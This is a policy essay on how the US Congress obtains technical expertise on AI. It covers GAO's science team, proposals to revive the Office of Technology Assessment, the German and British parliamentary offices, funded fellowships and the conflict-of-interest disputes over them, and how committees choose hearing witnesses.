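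*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 STAA assessments, finished or continuing, since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles and cover subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and cybersecurity. None of the titles refers to alignment or to testing whether an advanced model pursues the goals its developers intended.

STAA probably has more influence on AI bills through informal help than through its assessments. In 2023 and 2024 GAO gave technical advice on AI to congressional staff more than 67 times. In one case its experts advised a committee's staff for six months before the markup of several AI bills, sometimes replying within 24 hours. In July 2024 they answered a committee chair's questions about another draft in less than a day. However, these figures don't show whether the advice changed any clause.

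The team writes two-page "Spotlights" for members, which typically take three months to produce. It had published 53 by early 2025, five of them on AI. GAO's chief scientist also holds weekly office hours in a House office building, and in 2024 senior officials contacted more than 150 members who held no leading committee post, a group OTA had neglected.

Kevin Kosar told Transformer that STAA was "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement for OTA. The team's record supports him, although the team works faster than OTA did and is open to more members. Assessment is only part of its job, and no bipartisan board of legislators backs its work. GAO created the team through an internal reorganisation, so no statute guarantees that it will continue. Its funding also depends on Congress's view of GAO as a whole.

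### What an auditor's enemies can do to its scientists

That last weakness became serious in June 2025, when the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut GAO's funding by 49 per cent, or $396.5 million. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025), an article for an advocacy group that wants to bring back OTA, reported that about 2,200 employees could lose their jobs and that GAO might have to give up technology assessment. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, warned that the agency would have to "stop all technical assistance" to members.

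The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cole, said the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Democrats thought the real reason was GAO's finding that the White House had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had appropriated. The dispute was about audits and budget law and had little to do with technology, but it threatened GAO's scientists too. GAO's practice of starting its own assessments may also have become harder to defend after Cole objected to self-directed work in general.

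The cut did not become law. Congress gave GAO $811.9 million for 2026, the same as for 2025. But costs keep rising, and Brown, GAO's acting head, told senators in April 2026 that the agency would have to reduce its staff further even if it received the $860 million it wanted for 2027. That budget would support 3,210 full-time posts, about 10 per cent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, who oppose the House's bill for 2027, say it would cut GAO's funding and eliminate more than 1,000 jobs.

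GAO's request lists spending under staff, infrastructure and a few other headings, with no separate figure for STAA. A team of 100 to 175 people would cost roughly $22 million to $39 million a year before overheads, based on the agency's average staff cost of about $221,000 per post in the 2026 budget. OTA had about $22 million in its last full year, or about $45 million in today's money.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, has drafted a bill that would give the team more protection. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make STAA a permanent part of GAO in law, with ten years' authorisation and $13.4 million a year. STAA would have to tell all members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyse, and it would recruit specialists in AI and other fields. At GAO's average cost, $13.4 million would pay for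 about 60 people, so it makes more sense as a guaranteed minimum or an addition than as the team's whole budget. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members to introduce the bill.

### The 2019 review

STAA was less than a year old when the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit chartered by Congress, reported on whether Congress needed a separate science office. Congress had ordered the study in 2018 and told the Congressional Research Service to commission it. NAPA examined six kinds of support and found gaps in four: help in reaching outside experts, informal consultation, reports that take weeks or months instead of years, and "horizon scanning", the search for technologies that may matter later.

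NAPA recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small advisory office, rather than only strengthening the agencies or creating a new one. The new Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor would help members find expertise, and a council would coordinate the agencies' work. NAPA's advice gives little support to the case against bringing back OTA, though people have sometimes used it that way. According to the Congressional Research Service, NAPA did not evaluate a revival at all, because Congress had been building up GAO's assessments since 2002.

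Congress followed the cheaper half of the advice, putting more money into GAO and the Congressional Research Service but not creating the advisory office. Takano (2024), in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*, asked appropriators for a follow-up study of the gaps if they would not fund OTA. The House then asked GAO to report on the gaps, and GAO concluded in 2025 that it had "substantially closed" them. Its Spotlights and consultations are good evidence of this for two of the four gaps. The evidence is weaker for horizon scanning, where GAO had issued its first trends report only four months earlier. GAO was also assessing its own work, which is a poor substitute for the outside review that Takano wanted.

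The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has also drafted a bill for the missing half, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, the adviser's office would direct questions to the right agency, hold monthly briefings for both parties and keep a list of available science fellows. Either the adviser or the deputy would come from STAA, and the other from the Congressional Research Service. The House Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore would together choose the adviser for a five-year term. The Speaker and president pro tempore normally belong to their chamber's majority, so a party that controlled both chambers could choose the adviser alone. OTA's trouble with Senator Kennedy suggests that the minority would object. This bill also had no sponsor in July 2026.

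### Germany's office

The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has advised Germany's lower house of parliament since 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a public university and research centre, runs the office under a renewable contract with the Bundestag and employs its researchers. Parliament pays for the work and chooses the subjects.

The Bundestag's research committee oversees TAB. Other committees and the parliamentary parties can propose studies, and a small group with one member from each party tries to agree on which to accept before the research committee decides. The opposition therefore helps choose the questions, which makes it harder for either side to dismiss a study's findings as the other's. The search for agreement can also exclude a subject that one party does not want studied.

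TAB's researchers plan a project, commission papers from outside specialists and write the final report themselves. A full report often takes one to two years, about as long as OTA needed. Shorter background papers take months. By 2020, TAB had published AI studies on autonomous weapons and on discrimination by algorithms.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, TAB published a background paper on ChatGPT and similar language models. Steffen Albrecht, a TAB researcher, explained how the models work and why they generate false information, and considered how they might affect education, research and other fields. Transformer counts the paper among the first parliamentary studies of generative AI and says TABَ could produce it so quickly because Germany had kept the office.

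That explanation is only partly convincing, since GAO had a two-page Spotlight on generative AI ready by June 2023. The German paper came out weeks earlier and was much more thorough. GAO's first full assessment followed in 2024. So the advantage of TAB was that members could read a long study, rather than just a summary, while the subject was still new.

The Bundestag's research committee discussed the paper with Albrecht and other experts at a public session the same month. The study therefore reached legislators while they were interested, but there is no clear sign that it changed a law. The most important rules for AI in Germany were then being negotiated in Brussels, where the federal government had a vote and the Bundestag did not. Even when a parliament's experts work quickly, they can have little influence if another institution is writing the law.

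### Britain's office

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. It began in 1989, funded by charitable donations because the government would not pay for it. Parliament took over the funding in the 1990s and made the office permanent in 2001. A board of MPs, peers, outside scientists and parliamentary officials oversees POST and approves the subjects it studies.

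POST is best known for its POSTnotes, briefings of about four pages that take a few months to produce. An adviser on the permanent staff supervises each one, and outside experts review it. Doctoral students write many of them during placements of about three months, usually funded by research councils, learned societies or charities. This brings recent scientific training into Parliament cheaply, but the writer may be new to the subject, so the briefing relies heavily on interviews and reviewers.

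In 2020 POST published a note on interpretable machine learning, a part of alignment research that tries to make the reasons for a model's outputs understandable to people. It published a general explainer on AI in December 2023 and a note on AI's policy implications in January 2024. These briefings describe a debate and its evidence without recommending a policy. They help MPs ask better questions, but a four-page briefing doesn't contain enough detail to draft the technical clauses of a frontier AI law.

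TAB and POST are both still operating three decades after OTA closed, though neither has a formal role in making laws. Their small size may have helped, since closing either would save very little. It may also have helped that governments draft most legislation in Germany and Britain, so a parliamentary office is less of a threat to anyone's programme. But small offices in parliamentary systems can still lose their public funding, as Denmark's Board of Technology, one of Europe's best-known assessment bodies, did in 2011. The board carried on as a private foundation.

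POST's model would be the easier of the two for Congress to copy, and STAA's Spotlights already resemble POSTnotes. Congress has no equivalent of TAB's contract, under which politicians from all parties choose the question and a research institute answers it. Such an institute could hire alignment specialists on terms closer to a university's than a legislature's, but it would still have to decide whom to hire and what company funding they could accept.

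### The bill to bring OTA back

The 1972 Act that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office just by funding it. But Takano, a California Democrat, wants to rewrite the Act first. On 29 October 2026 he introduced H.R. 10946, which would revive the agency as the Congressional Office of Technology. Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster joined him, as did the California Republican Jay Obernolte, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026).

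Earlier versions had many more sponsors, but hardly any were House Republicans. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democrats and one other member as sponsors of the 2019 bill, which died in committee. The 2022 version, for which LegiScan lists 32 Democrats and no Republicans, also died in committee. A third attempt in 2023 attracted only 11 Democrats. Support from both parties is not entirely new, since a Republican senator, Thom Tillis, had helped introduce a companion bill. But Obernolte's support matters more than one extra sponsor's usually would, because he also co-wrote a draft federal framework for frontier AI.

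Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reported on 2 November that Congress had about two months left to pass the bill. At that point, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced further. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

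The bill would require the office to answer questions within two weeks, in response to the old complaint that OTA's studies came too late. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes a fast route for urgent questions alongside deeper, longer assessments. The two kinds of work need different methods. OTA's study of the polygraph was persuasive because a panel of people who disagreed had advised on it over several months. A good specialist can explain in two weeks how developers test a model for dangerous behaviour, but that is too little time to bring together the people who disagree about whether those tests work. On a disputed question, the quick answer will therefore be only as credible as the person who gives it.

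Speed also makes the old problem of duplication worse. In 1995 opponents said, with little evidence, that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Today GAO publishes technology assessments and sometimes comments on draft bills within a day, and the Congressional Research Service answers urgent questions on every subject. The bill requires the new office to coordinate with both. The Federation argues, fairly, that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and that the Congressional Research Service must cover everything. But the two-week answers, which sound most attractive to busy members, are also the part of the new office's work that overlaps most with what Congress already has.

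The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), Takano's previous version, would have let any member request an assessment, whereas the 1972 Act gives that right mainly to committee leaders. The board would have reviewed each request, and the office would then have decided which to accept and explained its decision. As far as practicable, the office would have done equal numbers of studies for members of each party. Staff could have given briefings and helped with draft legislation without going to the board.

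These changes address the right weakness, because in 1995 most members had never been able to use OTA. They also create a new one, because more than 500 people could request studies and a small office would have to refuse most of them. The rule on equal numbers would protect the minority, but it encourages everyone to count each study as belonging to one party. Giving preference to joint requests, like the one behind the polygraph study, would reward cooperation instead.

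The 2023 text would also have had the leaders of both parties in each chamber jointly appoint the board members from that chamber. The Act currently leaves the appointments to the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore, though it requires equal numbers from each party. Joint appointment would make it harder for a majority to pick only the minority members it likes.

The new office could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year. For AI, this is probably the most useful provision, since it could bring in people who have recently worked on the systems that Congress wants to regulate. It also creates a conflict of interest, because someone on leave from an AI developer might help a member define which models a bill covers and then return to a company that the definition affects. The 2023 version left the terms of these appointments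 to the board. Requiring appointees to disclose their financial interests and barring them from work that affects their employers would reduce the risk, but would also keep some of the best-informed people away from the questions they know most about. Outside-funded fellows in members' offices present a similar problem.

### How much a new office would cost

H.R. 10946 does not specify how much money the office would get. The most recent request was for $6 million, an amount Takano has sought repeatedly and 34 representatives supported in a letter in May 2025. The House included that amount in its 2020 spending bill, but the final version left it out. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

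Takano's $6 million would begin the rebuilding, while Graves's figure is for a full-sized agency, adapted to a Congress in which committees have less power than they did in the 1990s. Even so, the gap between the two figures is very large. Six million dollars is about 13 per cent of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. At GAO's average staff cost, it would pay for 27 people, with nothing left for contractors or offices. A typical OTA project cost half a million dollars, or about $1 million today, so the whole sum would pay for six such studies a year, but the office could not then also answer questions from every member within two weeks.

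Graves's estimate is more than twice OTA's old budget, which would be $45 million in today's money, and Transformer does not break the estimate down. High salaries for AI specialists would explain part of the difference, as would the cost of serving individual members as well as committees. A sensible budget for a modest but complete office might lie between the two, perhaps near OTA's $45 million. All of these amounts are tiny compared with total federal spending. Kosar thinks the difficulty is political, because voters tend to believe that Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to argue otherwise.

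Without funding, the bill could pass and change very little. OTA still exists in law but has had no staff since 1995, and a renamed office could also remain unstaffed.

### Whether enough members would want it

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists blames OTA's closure on a lack of demand and argues that a new office must build both demand and trust from the start. She wants it to have people who do what she calls boundary spanning, which means following both the research and the politics, learning what evidence would be useful and when, and keeping up relationships on both sides. The local intermediaries in the Nebraska water case did much the same job.

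Demand for technical help is higher now than Goldman's account of OTA might suggest. STAA's consultations rose to over 90 in 2024, and nearly half of Congress's standing committees used its quick help on science and technology over two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), which argues for the bill, quotes the California Democrat Sam Liccardo as saying that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress". Members most often ask for fast, private help with whatever they are working on. It is much less certain that they also want long public assessments, some of which will be awkward for their own side.

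GAO's experience is harder to explain with Goldman's argument. In 2024 the agency gave technical assistance to Congress more than 1,100 times, and it regularly works for the leaders of over 90 per cent of standing committees. The House Appropriations Committee still voted to halve GAO's budget the following year, though Congress's heavy use of the agency may have helped it survive the final negotiations.

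Demand from members will therefore help a new office only if some of them are willing to put political effort into its budget. One useful provision in the 2023 version of the bill would have required the board to report to the appropriators each year on how many requests the office had received and what it had done with them. The appropriators would then at least have known how many of their colleagues were using the office.

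## Fellowships that place specialists in Congress

H.R. 10946 would let a new office borrow specialists for up to a year. Members of Congress already borrow them as fellows, usually for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, has run a fellowship programme since 1973. A fellow costs the office nothing and can start within months. But whoever pays the fellow may care about the laws the fellow works on. Since 2023 critics have accused both technology companies and a foundation worried about AI catastrophe of using fellowships to influence Congress.

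### From application to draft bill

Most programmes choose the fellows first and find them offices afterwards. AAAS coordinates a scheme in which scientific societies select and pay their own fellows. At the American Geophysical Union, a committee of former fellows and members with policy experience reviews the applications and interviews the finalists, according to AGU's *Review Process*. TechCongress, a non-profit founded in 2015 by a former congressional aide, gives its fellows three weeks of orientation before they interview with members of Congress and committees. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which specialises in AI and biotechnology, starts with about ten weeks of part-time training. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon then funds a placement if a fellow and a host agree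 on one.

Offices can turn a fellow down, but fellows often have more bargaining power. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), Kiri Wagstaff counted about 90 openings for 36 AAAS congressional fellows. Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona on AI in 2023 and 2024. Wagstaff had a panel interview on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August.

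Fellows do much the same work as the permanent staff. TechCongress (2026) says its fellows will report to a senior aide, such as the legislative director. Wagstaff analysed AI bills, met companies, constituents and federal agencies, looked for partners in the other party and trained Kelly's staff to use AI. Fellows can also propose and draft legislation, although only a member of Congress can introduce it.

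As a fellow, Wagstaff began by listing ideas for AI bills, and Kelly commented on them and chose priorities. Within a year, one idea had become the Consumers LEARN AI Act, a bill with support from both parties. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write a national strategy for teaching the public what AI can and cannot do, and to run a campaign to carry it out. Kelly introduced it on 30 July 2024 with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and a House version followed in September. Congress did not pass it, and in May 2025 its sponsors reintroduced it combined with another bill on AI education.

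### The programmes in 2026

AAAS runs by far the largest programme. It chose 148 fellows for 2025–26, sending 102 to the executive branch and 38 to Congress (AAAS, *2025 STPF fellowship template media release*, 2026). Six of the 38 in Congress belong to a special AI group, which candidates could apply to directly for the first time in the 2026–27 round. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, Politico, 2023) reported that in 2023 AAAS had placed more than 270 fellows across Congress and federal agencies. The sponsors of the 2025–26 class include AAAS itself, the Moore Foundation and scientific societies.

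TechCongress placed 15 fellows in January 2026, fewer than the 20 it had hoped to recruit (TechCongress 2025). Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine of the 15 job descriptions in TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* mention AI, in areas such as national security, energy and the future of work. None mentions alignment or the testing of frontier models. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave TechCongress its first money. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, told Bordelon in 2023 that the program had since stopped taking corporate money and relied on charities such as the Knight and Ford foundations.

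Horizon is younger but has grown quickly. It placed more than 80 fellows in full-time posts between 2022 and early 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Many went to federal agencies or think tanks. Fellows can stay for up to two years. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

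Horizon offered its 2026 fellows $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. The Federation of American Scientists advertised a stipend of $154,000 for its congressional fellowship that year. AI companies pay much more than either. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon keeps its pay moderate partly because it wants people who would later accept a government salary. When TechCongress recruited specifically for AI safety in 2024, it offered $190,000, but the posts were in executive agencies and it promised to run the scheme only once.

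The Foundation for American Innovation instead teaches AI policy to people who already work in Washington. Its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lasts eight weeks, usually takes two or three hours a week and offers a $1,500 stipend, which government staff may need their ethics office's permission to accept. The fellowship advertised 20 places for summer 2026 and lists 38 current and former fellows, 15 of them with jobs in Congress, including the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee. Samuel Hammond, who leads the foundation's AI work, told Transformer that technical talent was scarce in government, "especially on the right".

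The Foundation for American Innovation has renamed the course for its next class. Its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* requires no technical background and covers energy, chips, defence and jobs. The session on safety is about children and the family. The course reaches staff who are paid by Congress and will still be in their jobs when a bill comes up. But it does not give an office someone who could judge a developer's claim about alignment.

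These organisations are financially linked. Impala's grant profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, shows that Horizon has given $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Comparing the programmes therefore doesn't cleanly separate those with Horizon's money from those without it.

### What the ethics rules allow

The House generally forbids private money for official work. A 1990 letter reproduced in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and don't give special interests an undue advantage. Members may choose their own fellows but may not raise money for the programmes that send them. They also should not give fellows duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly.

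The Senate has a similar test. Its ethics manual, which POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way that Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* quotes, bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and tells senators to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The Senate also requires more disclosure. Under Rule XLI in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone from outside the government who works full time for the Senate for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much when the work starts, every quarter, and when it ends.

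These rules don't match the reason most offices want a fellow. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told a House committee that the purpose was to educate fellows, "not to provide free labor for congressional offices". On a strict reading, a fellow paid by an AI company could not work on AI bills, which is the work the office needs help with. The rules are also easier to apply to companies than to foundations. A chipmaker clearly benefits from looser export rules, but it is less obvious that a charity "benefits" from a law it thinks will make the world safer.

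Congress has also enforced its rules poorly. Stretton, in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, reported that POGO examined 2,014 Senate forms going back to 1988. About 16 per cent of the report forms did not name the source of the fellow's pay. In one programme with 87 alumni, just under half had served in Senate offices, and 76 per cent of those had no paperwork on file. The House kept no records of fellows. Stretton asked the House to adopt the Senate's rules, and asked both chambers to put the forms online and ban fellows from lobbying their former office for a year.

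Even an accurate form may name only an intermediary. One fellow listed AAAS as the source of a salary that came from IEEE-USA, which represents engineers. Horizon's funding is even harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, shows about $10.9 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage charitable accounts for other people, so the filings don't identify the original donors. A Senate form that named Horizon would follow the rule but wouldn't identify them either.

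### The dispute over Horizon

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made Horizon widely known in October 2023, while senators were drafting their first plans for AI rules. Horizon began in 2022 as a project of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which set aside nearly $3 million for the first class of fellows. Most of the foundation's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

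Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then working on AI with three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Politico found that each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked, or had worked, for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

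Some critics thought this would direct Congress's attention to the wrong problems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that speculation about extinction would distract lawmakers from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI was already causing. Raji also thought a licensing system would protect the leading companies, since few others could meet its requirements.

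Stretton objected to financial ties with AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. There were also personal ties, including a senior Open Philanthropy official's marriage to Anthropic's president. Stretton saw this as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

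Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told the Chronicle that Horizon also refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that rules for frontier models would mainly burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from the Anthropic investment to charity.

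Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's spokesman said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

By 2025 the argument had moved to computer chips. In November the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon fellows had worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", and another had studied such controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. The Examiner also revealed that Good Ventures,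 another of Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropic bodies, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

The Examiner's main example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but Wagstaff does not list it among the final act's AI provisions. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

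Horizon told the Examiner that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors had varied politics, and that host organisations alone directed the fellows' work. The Examiner's own count supports part of this, with nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Fellows serving different parties could still share a position on AI, because concern about advanced AI and about Chinese access to chips exists in both parties. The Trump administration's attack on effective altruism in 2026 has since made Horizon's origins more of a political liability.

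### Fellows with technology companies behind them

Bordelon's December 2023 article described a more direct connection to industry. That July, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and also advised OpenAI, had dinner with the head of AAAS. Mundie warned that AAAS's next class would not start until September 2024 and so could not advise Congress before then. AAAS agreed to create a special AI group, and in October 2023 six fellows started work with the Senate Banking Committee and in the offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Kelly, Ron Wyden and Bill Cassidy.

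Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the new group's money, after Mundie wrote to friends who ran some of them. Foundations, non-profits and individuals supplied the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon. AAAS said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where fellows were placed. Its main fellowship programme received nothing from the five companies that year.

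Stretton compared the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Mundie defended it by saying that good policy on a new technology requires talking to the people who build it. That is a reason to hear from companies as witnesses, when their interest is obvious to everyone, but it doesn't explain why companies should help pay for the person who advises the senator afterwards.

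Moore made a better argument for fellowships in general, which is that fellows who know the technology help offices resist lobbyists. As an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, he had to prepare a position on a cybersecurity bill and could find nobody in Congress to answer his technical questions. He went to a big technology company for help and felt "deeply uncomfortable" about it. An office without a fellow may depend more on interested parties, so it is fair to compare a fellow's advice with the advice the office would otherwise get.

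### Three parts of the conflict-of-interest charge

If funders have used fellowships to steer Congress, they must have influenced who was chosen or the work fellows did, and congressional offices must have acted differently as a result. The public evidence is best on how programmes choose fellows.

Levine said Open Philanthropy did not actively screen or place fellows, even when Horizon's founders were still its consultants. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also welcomed "ideological diversity" and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. The funder's priorities therefore affected the early invitation to apply, even if it played no part in screening applicants. Horizon's later description of the fellowship left this language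 out.

According to the Examiner, some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI, so agreement with those arguments cannot have been a condition of entry. But a few essays are weak evidence of what the typical fellow thinks. A programme devoted to AI and biotechnology will also attract people who already think those technologies unusually dangerous, even if nobody asks applicants for their views. To measure any bias in selection, Horizon would have to compare the views of accepted and rejected applicants.

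TechCongress has a stricter safeguard. Moore told Bordelon that applicants who wanted to work only on AI, or only on cryptocurrency, were a "red flag". This makes it harder for a single-issue movement to place its members in Congress. But it could also hurt AI safety by excluding many alignment researchers, who often acquire their expertise by working on little else for years.

The fellows' work is harder to assess, partly because critics have mixed up the funders' financial interests with their policy aims. Moskovitz's promise to give away any profit weakens the financial charge against Horizon. The AI companies also disagreed about regulation: OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it. The claim that Horizon's funders have policy aims is much stronger, because Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted to reduce catastrophic risks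 from AI. Work on export controls fits that aim, but other projects that Zwetsloot described to the Chronicle, such as a free Covid testing programme and audits of AI tools for fairness, have little to do with it.

A match between the fellows' work and the funder's aims doesn't prove that the funder directed the work. Almost anyone at the Bureau of Industry and Security might study export controls. The offices leading on AI had the most reason to want an AI specialist, so fellows would probably have ended up there without any plan. But fellows can choose between offices, and those with strong views about AI can look for a member who shares them. The funder doesn't need to give instructions if it has supported people who would choose that work anyway.

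The companies' money raises the same difficulty. Wagstaff belonged to the AAAS group they helped to fund, and Wagstaff's best-documented bill would teach consumers about AI without placing any duty on AI companies, so the companies had no reason to dislike it. The bill could still be a sensible response to a real problem, and Wagstaff had good reason to think the public needs such lessons. By February 2026, a database that Wagstaff cites had recorded 891 court cases in which the decision mentioned problems with generative AI, and lawyers were still citing cases that AI had invented.

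Better records would at least show who paid for work on which subjects. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, which the Senate Commerce Committee has published, would require yearly audits of the temporary fellows who carry out the act's AI work, including who pays them and what they do. The act covers executive agencies but not Congress. Young, one of its two sponsors, had a Horizon fellow in his office in 2023.

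Outsiders are least able to judge whether an office would have acted without its fellow. Banks was a hawk on China before he hosted a Horizon fellow, and national security hawks had their own reasons to support export controls. His office's letters about Nvidia don't help settle the question, because it wrote them while the fellow was there. Even if Banks made every decision himself, the fellow could have helped him do more about export controls without changing his mind, as lobbyists do for legislators in Hall and Deardorff's model.

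Wagstaff's account is better evidence of influence, because Kelly chose from a list that Wagstaff had written. Without Wagstaff, Kelly's office might have produced a different AI bill or none. But this is one fellow's description of one bill, so it can't show how often fellows make this difference.

### Careers and legislation

The programmes have better data on fellows' careers than on their effect on legislation. By mid-2025 TechCongress had placed 123 people, of whom 30, about a quarter, became full-time congressional staff. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds wanted to stay, and blamed the difference on a shortage of money in Congress. Kevin Kosar complains that most of the expertise fellowships bring in leaves after a year or two, just when the fellow has learned how Congress works.

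Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme by then had stayed in policy or public service. This result includes jobs at think tanks and agencies as well as in Congress, so it is not directly comparable with TechCongress's much weaker one. Founders Pledge interviewed current and former fellows and other people in policy, and recommended Horizon, but thought it was too early to judge confidently how the fellowship had affected careers. It did not estimate any effect on legislation.

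Retention matters in its own right, since the ethics rules treat fellowships as education and Congress needs experienced staff. But it is weak evidence of influence, because a fellow who leaves after a year may have written an important definition, and one who stays for ten years may work on something other than AI.

The evidence of fellows' effect on legislation comes mainly from the programmes' own lists of achievements. TechCongress says its fellows contributed to the National Secure Data Service Act, which concerns the secure sharing of federal data and became law as part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It also says they supported Senator John Thune's 2023 bill to make companies assess the effects of AI and certify their own riskier systems. These claims are plausible, but "contributed" and "supported" could describe anything from writing a clause to preparing a hearing.

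If about 90 offices seek a fellow and only 36 get one, researchers could estimate the effect of fellows by comparing the AI bills and amendments that the two groups produce, adjusting for each group's earlier record. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows choose their offices and may choose the busiest ones, but it would still be more informative than a list of successes. AAAS could make it possible by publishing which offices asked for a fellow.

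## Hearings and closed forums on AI in Congress

Unlike a fellow, who advises one office in private, a witness at a congressional hearing speaks in public to members of both parties, so people who disagree with a claim can hear it and answer it. But witnesses need an invitation, and the majority party controls most of the invitations. In 2023 the Senate discussed AI at public hearings and at a series of closed meetings with company heads, researchers and campaigners.

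### Who gets invited

Committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them, and the chair then usually invites them by formal letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite people from only one side. Most people accept, because they want to publicise their opinions. Committees can subpoena people who refuse, and can also subpoena documents, but they use subpoenas mostly in investigations. For frontier AI, the documents could be more useful than the testimony, since outside experts often lack developers' unpublished test results.

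The minority party has had a right to call its own witnesses since the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970. In the House, a majority of a committee's minority members can request at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose, as long as they ask before the hearing ends. They rarely need to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), because the two sides usually agree on a list beforehand. The minority on the House Financial Services Committee used the rule in April 2017 and got a second day of hearings. When the minority invokes the rule, the chair still sets the date and decides how the witnesses will appear, and the majority can rule testimony irrelevant. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations.

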